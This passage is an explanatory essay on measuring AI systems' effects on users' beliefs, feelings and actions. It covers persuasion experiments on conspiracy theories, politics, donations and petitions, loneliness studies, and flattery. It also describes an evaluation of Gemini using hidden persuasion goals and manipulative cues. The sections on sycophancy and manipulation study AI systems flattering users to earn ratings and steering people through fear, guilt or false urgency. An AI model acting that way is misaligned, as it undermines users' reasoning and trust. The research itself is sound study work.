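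The two tests can disagree because the model works from a person's real past choices in a prediction test, but only from its own past choices in a simulation. Suppose someone chooses left 50 times and then, after the change, right 50 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a simulation that follows this rule never switches from left to right. Carroll and colleagues' forecasts are simulations of this kind, so accurate predictions of a user's next choice would not be enough to support them.

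A company could run a harder test by giving a small random group of users the new recommender and comparing their behaviour over several months with the forecast. A model that only copied recent choices would probably fail. Even if a model passed, its estimates might show a stronger preference where users' choices were only more consistent, as in the panda example. To detect that error, researchers would need evidence the model had not been trained to match, such as interviews about what the users like.

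*Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur is moving towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) is more moderate and treats accurate prediction of behaviour as one part of the evidence for attributing mental states to a model. The same caution applies to the hidden preferences in a model of users, because several accounts of what users want may predict their choices equally well.

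Some decisions don't require choosing between those accounts. A company worried that its users will stop reading local news can forecast how much of it they will read and set a limit on the decline. Carroll and colleagues mention defining harm by behaviour in this way. It would remove the need for a choice model, but it would not describe people's preferences, so the company would not learn whether its readers had lost interest in local news or could no longer find it.

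## What have experiments on people measured about AI's influence on beliefs and feelings?

Some researchers have studied real people instead of simulated users. They randomly assign participants either to talk to an AI system or to do something else, then ask both groups about a belief or a feeling. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' answers identifies the conversation's average effect on what people *report*.

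An experiment that also records a later action, such as a donation, has at least three paths in its graph:

conversation → belief → survey answer

conversation → belief → donation

conversation → donation

As with posts and clicks, random assignment identifies the total effects on the answer and the donation, but not the effect on the belief itself or how much of the effect on donations comes from a change in belief. A persuasive chatbot may also increase donations by making people feel guilty or by asking at a good moment.

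A system has an incentive to change a person's belief only if its reward depends on that belief, but in most of these experiments researchers just instructed an already trained model to persuade. A large effect shows that a system rewarded for changing the belief could receive a lot of reward, but not that any deployed system is rewarded for doing so.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory or against it

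*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that talking to a chatbot made people believe conspiracy theories less, a shift towards accuracy. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same kind of conversation could make people believe them more.

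In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a version of GPT-4o that lacked almost all of its usual safeguards. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Average belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

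Random assignment identifies only the 25.7-point gap between the two groups. No group talked about an unrelated subject, so dividing that gap into a rise in one group and a fall in the other requires assuming that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. Costello and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which people who talked about an unrelated subject hardly changed their minds.

An arrow from "conversation with an AI" to "belief in the theory" therefore has no sign until the diagram specifies which side the AI takes, and the AI's instructions may not determine that. In a later experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote the theories. Belief rose by 16 to 23 points with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory.

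In another experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it was told to argue against a theory, belief still fell by 11.0 points, but when it was told to argue for one, belief rose by only 4.6. That average includes the 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, belief must have risen by about 8.

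Accurate statements could still mislead people. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy rose by 5.1 points when the AI was instructed to be accurate and by about 11 points when it was not. Checking the accuracy of each statement an AI made would therefore not reveal which way it was pushing people.

People in the first experiment also reacted unevenly, which the averages don't show. When the model argued against the theory, 16 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points toward its position. They accounted for at least 6.4 points of the 12.1-point average fall, or more than half. When the model argued for the theory, only 7 per cent moved that far, so they may have accounted for as little as 2.8 points of the 13.6-point average rise. The two averages are nearly the same size, so someone who wants to limit large effects on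 individuals also needs to know these percentages.

After the pro-conspiracy conversations, a second conversation corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. A new false belief is evidently easy to reverse if someone knows which claims were false and the believer stays to listen. The experiment didn't test beliefs that people had held for months.

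### What remains after ten months

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most of them talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared their later opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial effect on their opinions remained.

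In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, but the AI had a larger average effect than any of the human groups. Between 5 and 10 months later, 2,782 participants rated their agreement again.

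In a separate experiment with 2,888 people, an AI or a professional fundraiser asked each participant to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later.

| Outcome, compared with a neutral chat | Right after the conversation | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, AI persuader | +12.9 points | +1.9 points |
| Agreement, human persuader | +7.3 points | +0.4 points, not clearly different from zero |
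| Donation, AI persuader | +21.3 pence | No detectable effect |
| Donation, professional fundraiser | +6.6 pence | No detectable effect |

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a good reason to think the remaining 1.9 points reflect a real change of opinion, but a weaker reason to think the other 11 points do. Those may reflect changes of opinion that faded, or answers that never matched what participants thought.

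The relevant figure depends on the decision. For a campaign that talks to people on the evening before a vote, the effect is close to 12.9 points. Someone worried about lasting changes in political views would start from 1.9 points and add any effect of repeated conversations, which the experiment didn't measure. If a system's reward depends on opinions at the end of a conversation, its incentive depends on the larger effect, however quickly that effect fades.

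### Loneliness with and without a chatbot

Experiments on loneliness seem to disagree, mainly because they make different comparisons. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites evidence that talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieves loneliness. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

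In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of topic. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the change may have had another cause, such as the season.

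Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but participants chose how long to talk, and someone who had a bad month might both grow lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

The same problem affects the comparison of voice and text, even though the researchers assigned these at random. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users who spent as much time with the chatbot. But the more expressive voice led people to talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Holding that time constant removes any effect the chatbot had on loneliness by changing how long people talked. It also compares text users who chose to talk for a long time with more typical voice users, who may differ from them in other ways.

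In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block access. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more in-person contact. Most participants mainly used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2 per cent of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. An assistant may therefore affect loneliness even when people use it mainly for practical tasks.

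The evidence has two weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel more sociable after two weeks. The control group's one-day break was meant to reduce this problem but can't remove it. Two weeks after the experiment, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, but 76 per cent of the two-week group and only 66 per cent of the control group answered the follow-up survey, so those who answered may not have been comparable.

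The benefit of giving up AI didn't depend on how many minutes a day people had used it, but it was larger for people who had had an account longer. Daily use may therefore be a poor guide to who would benefit from stopping, even though it was correlated with loneliness in Fang and colleagues' data.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how warm the AI was by adjusting the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, so that it either sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. In the main experiment, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of it every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

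At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. A diagram with a single node for "feelings about the chatbot" would not show that people were enjoying it less while growing more attached to it.

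Attachment was highest with *moderately* relationship-seeking versions. The arrow from warmth to attachment therefore represents an effect that can be positive or negative, and making a very warm chatbot slightly cooler might increase attachment.

### What carried the effect?

Zhao and colleagues examined whether people who gave up AI felt less lonely because they saw more of others. They estimated that giving up AI reduced loneliness by 0.025 standard deviations through time spent socialising and by 0.054 through satisfaction with social life. They rightly call this analysis exploratory, because they randomly assigned people to give up AI but not to socialise. Recovering from an illness, for example, could have made someone both more sociable and less lonely.

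Researchers can avoid this problem when the intermediate variable is a feature of the conversation, because they can randomize that feature too. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. In some conversations, the researchers limited its message length and reply speed to those of the human debaters. This cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, and left it no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

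This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write in the time available. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the limit also made participants feel less understood by the AI and find it more human. Eronen's objection to "fat-handed" interventions applies here too.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate seven mechanisms that might have raised donations, including emotion, anticipated regret and information about what a donation achieves. The AI scored higher than the fundraisers on all seven, so the researchers couldn't tell from the ratings which mechanism had raised donations. They suspect that the ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

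### Signing a petition without changing one's mind

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI asked participants to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, using their own name and email address. These conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a control group that talked to an AI about something non-political.

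The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, but all eight raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points. Giving people information about the issue changed opinions the most and produced the fewest extra signatures.

A strategy that barely changed average support still added at least 16 points to signing. Unless it raised support in some people and lowered it in others, changes in support, as the survey measured it, can't explain most of that effect. The researchers also report that effects on support and on signing were uncorrelated, with coefficients of 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies. These correlations are weaker evidence, because with 15 conditions a coefficient of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5.

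Further analysis suggests why the effects on opinions and signatures differed. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Someone who already agrees strongly has little room to agree more, but may still need prompting to sign.

A chatbot rewarded for each signature could therefore have a weak incentive to change opinions and a strong incentive to get sympathetic people to act. A path-specific objective that treated support for the cause as the delicate state would remove only the weak incentive. The rest of the effect might work through another hidden state, such as guilt or a sense of commitment, which the designers would then also have to treat as delicate.

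Costello and colleagues found a similar gap between what people believe and what they would say in public. In their last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of participants willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for it, that share rose by at most 8.8 points with any model, and the rise was never statistically clear, although several of the models had raised private belief considerably. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe. The posts were an exercise, so the experiment measured intentions rather than actual sharing.

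People's reports of their own behaviour can also differ from records of it. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the control group did. The ChatGPT records of the 326 participants who shared them showed no significant difference. This doesn't prove that people misreported their use, because the estimate from the records is too imprecise to rule out a reduction as large as the reported one, and the records don't cover other AI assistants.

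### Flattery and the system's reward

To learn about incentives, researchers need to know how a change in a person's state affects the system's reward. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) comes close to measuring this. It reports that talking to a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict than talking to a non-flattering one did. They also trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

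Training a chatbot on such ratings would reward flattery, but that isn't enough to establish an instrumental control incentive on the user's view of the conflict. People may give high ratings because the chatbot has convinced them that they were in the right, in which case it gains by convincing them. But they may instead give high ratings because they enjoy praise, and then their changed view is a side effect.

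To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to know how someone would rate a flattering answer if they still saw the conflict as they would have after an unflattering one. This rating is a nested counterfactual, and randomly assigning people to the two kinds of AI doesn't reveal it. The company can decide whether to penalise flattery directly without knowing it, but needs it to predict whether removing only the incentive to influence users' views would stop the flattery. A chatbot that earned its ratings through praise alone would continue to flatter people.

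In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a program to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points for open-source models and by about 0.6 points for commercial ones. Across the experiments, the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

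A graph of the trained system would show no path through participants' actual opinions to the predicted score, as with a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. But earlier replies had changed the opinions of the people the predictor learned from.

### Testing a model for harmful manipulation

AI developers have begun testing their models for manipulation in experiments with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The evaluation separately measures how often the model uses eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and how often people change their beliefs or act.

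Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to Gemini or read a set of cards. In every conversation Gemini had a hidden goal of promoting one option, and in half it was also instructed to use manipulative cues. Afterwards participants could take small actions in line with their choice, such as agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

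In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. But the instructed version had no detectably greater effect, even though it used cues more than three times as often. Counting cues is therefore a poor way to predict how much a model will influence people, although Akbulut and colleagues regard an attempt at manipulation as harmful even when it fails.

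Another limitation is that the measure of success counts every change of mind in the direction Gemini was promoting, including changes that followed a sound argument. To find out which changes came from manipulation, the researchers checked which cues occurred in successful conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, and disparaging other groups was correlated with more. But the researchers didn't assign the cues at random. If Gemini appealed to fear mainly when people resisted, the correlation would be negative even if the appeals worked.

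The results also depend on what Gemini is compared with. In the conversations about supplements, participants who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely than those who read the cards to become more convinced of their initial view. This doesn't mean that Gemini weakened their views, because the cards also argued for one side, and the supplement cards, which the researchers presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive.

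Here too, the effects on belief and action differed. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than the others to act, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. A company that tested only beliefs, or only people in Western countries, would have missed this.

The researchers invented the investments and supplements because they could not ethically expose people to real harm. Even the milder version of Gemini had a hidden goal, so the 8.8 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the model manipulates users when nobody has told it to persuade them. That rate may depend on what its training rewarded, which the evaluation doesn't cover.
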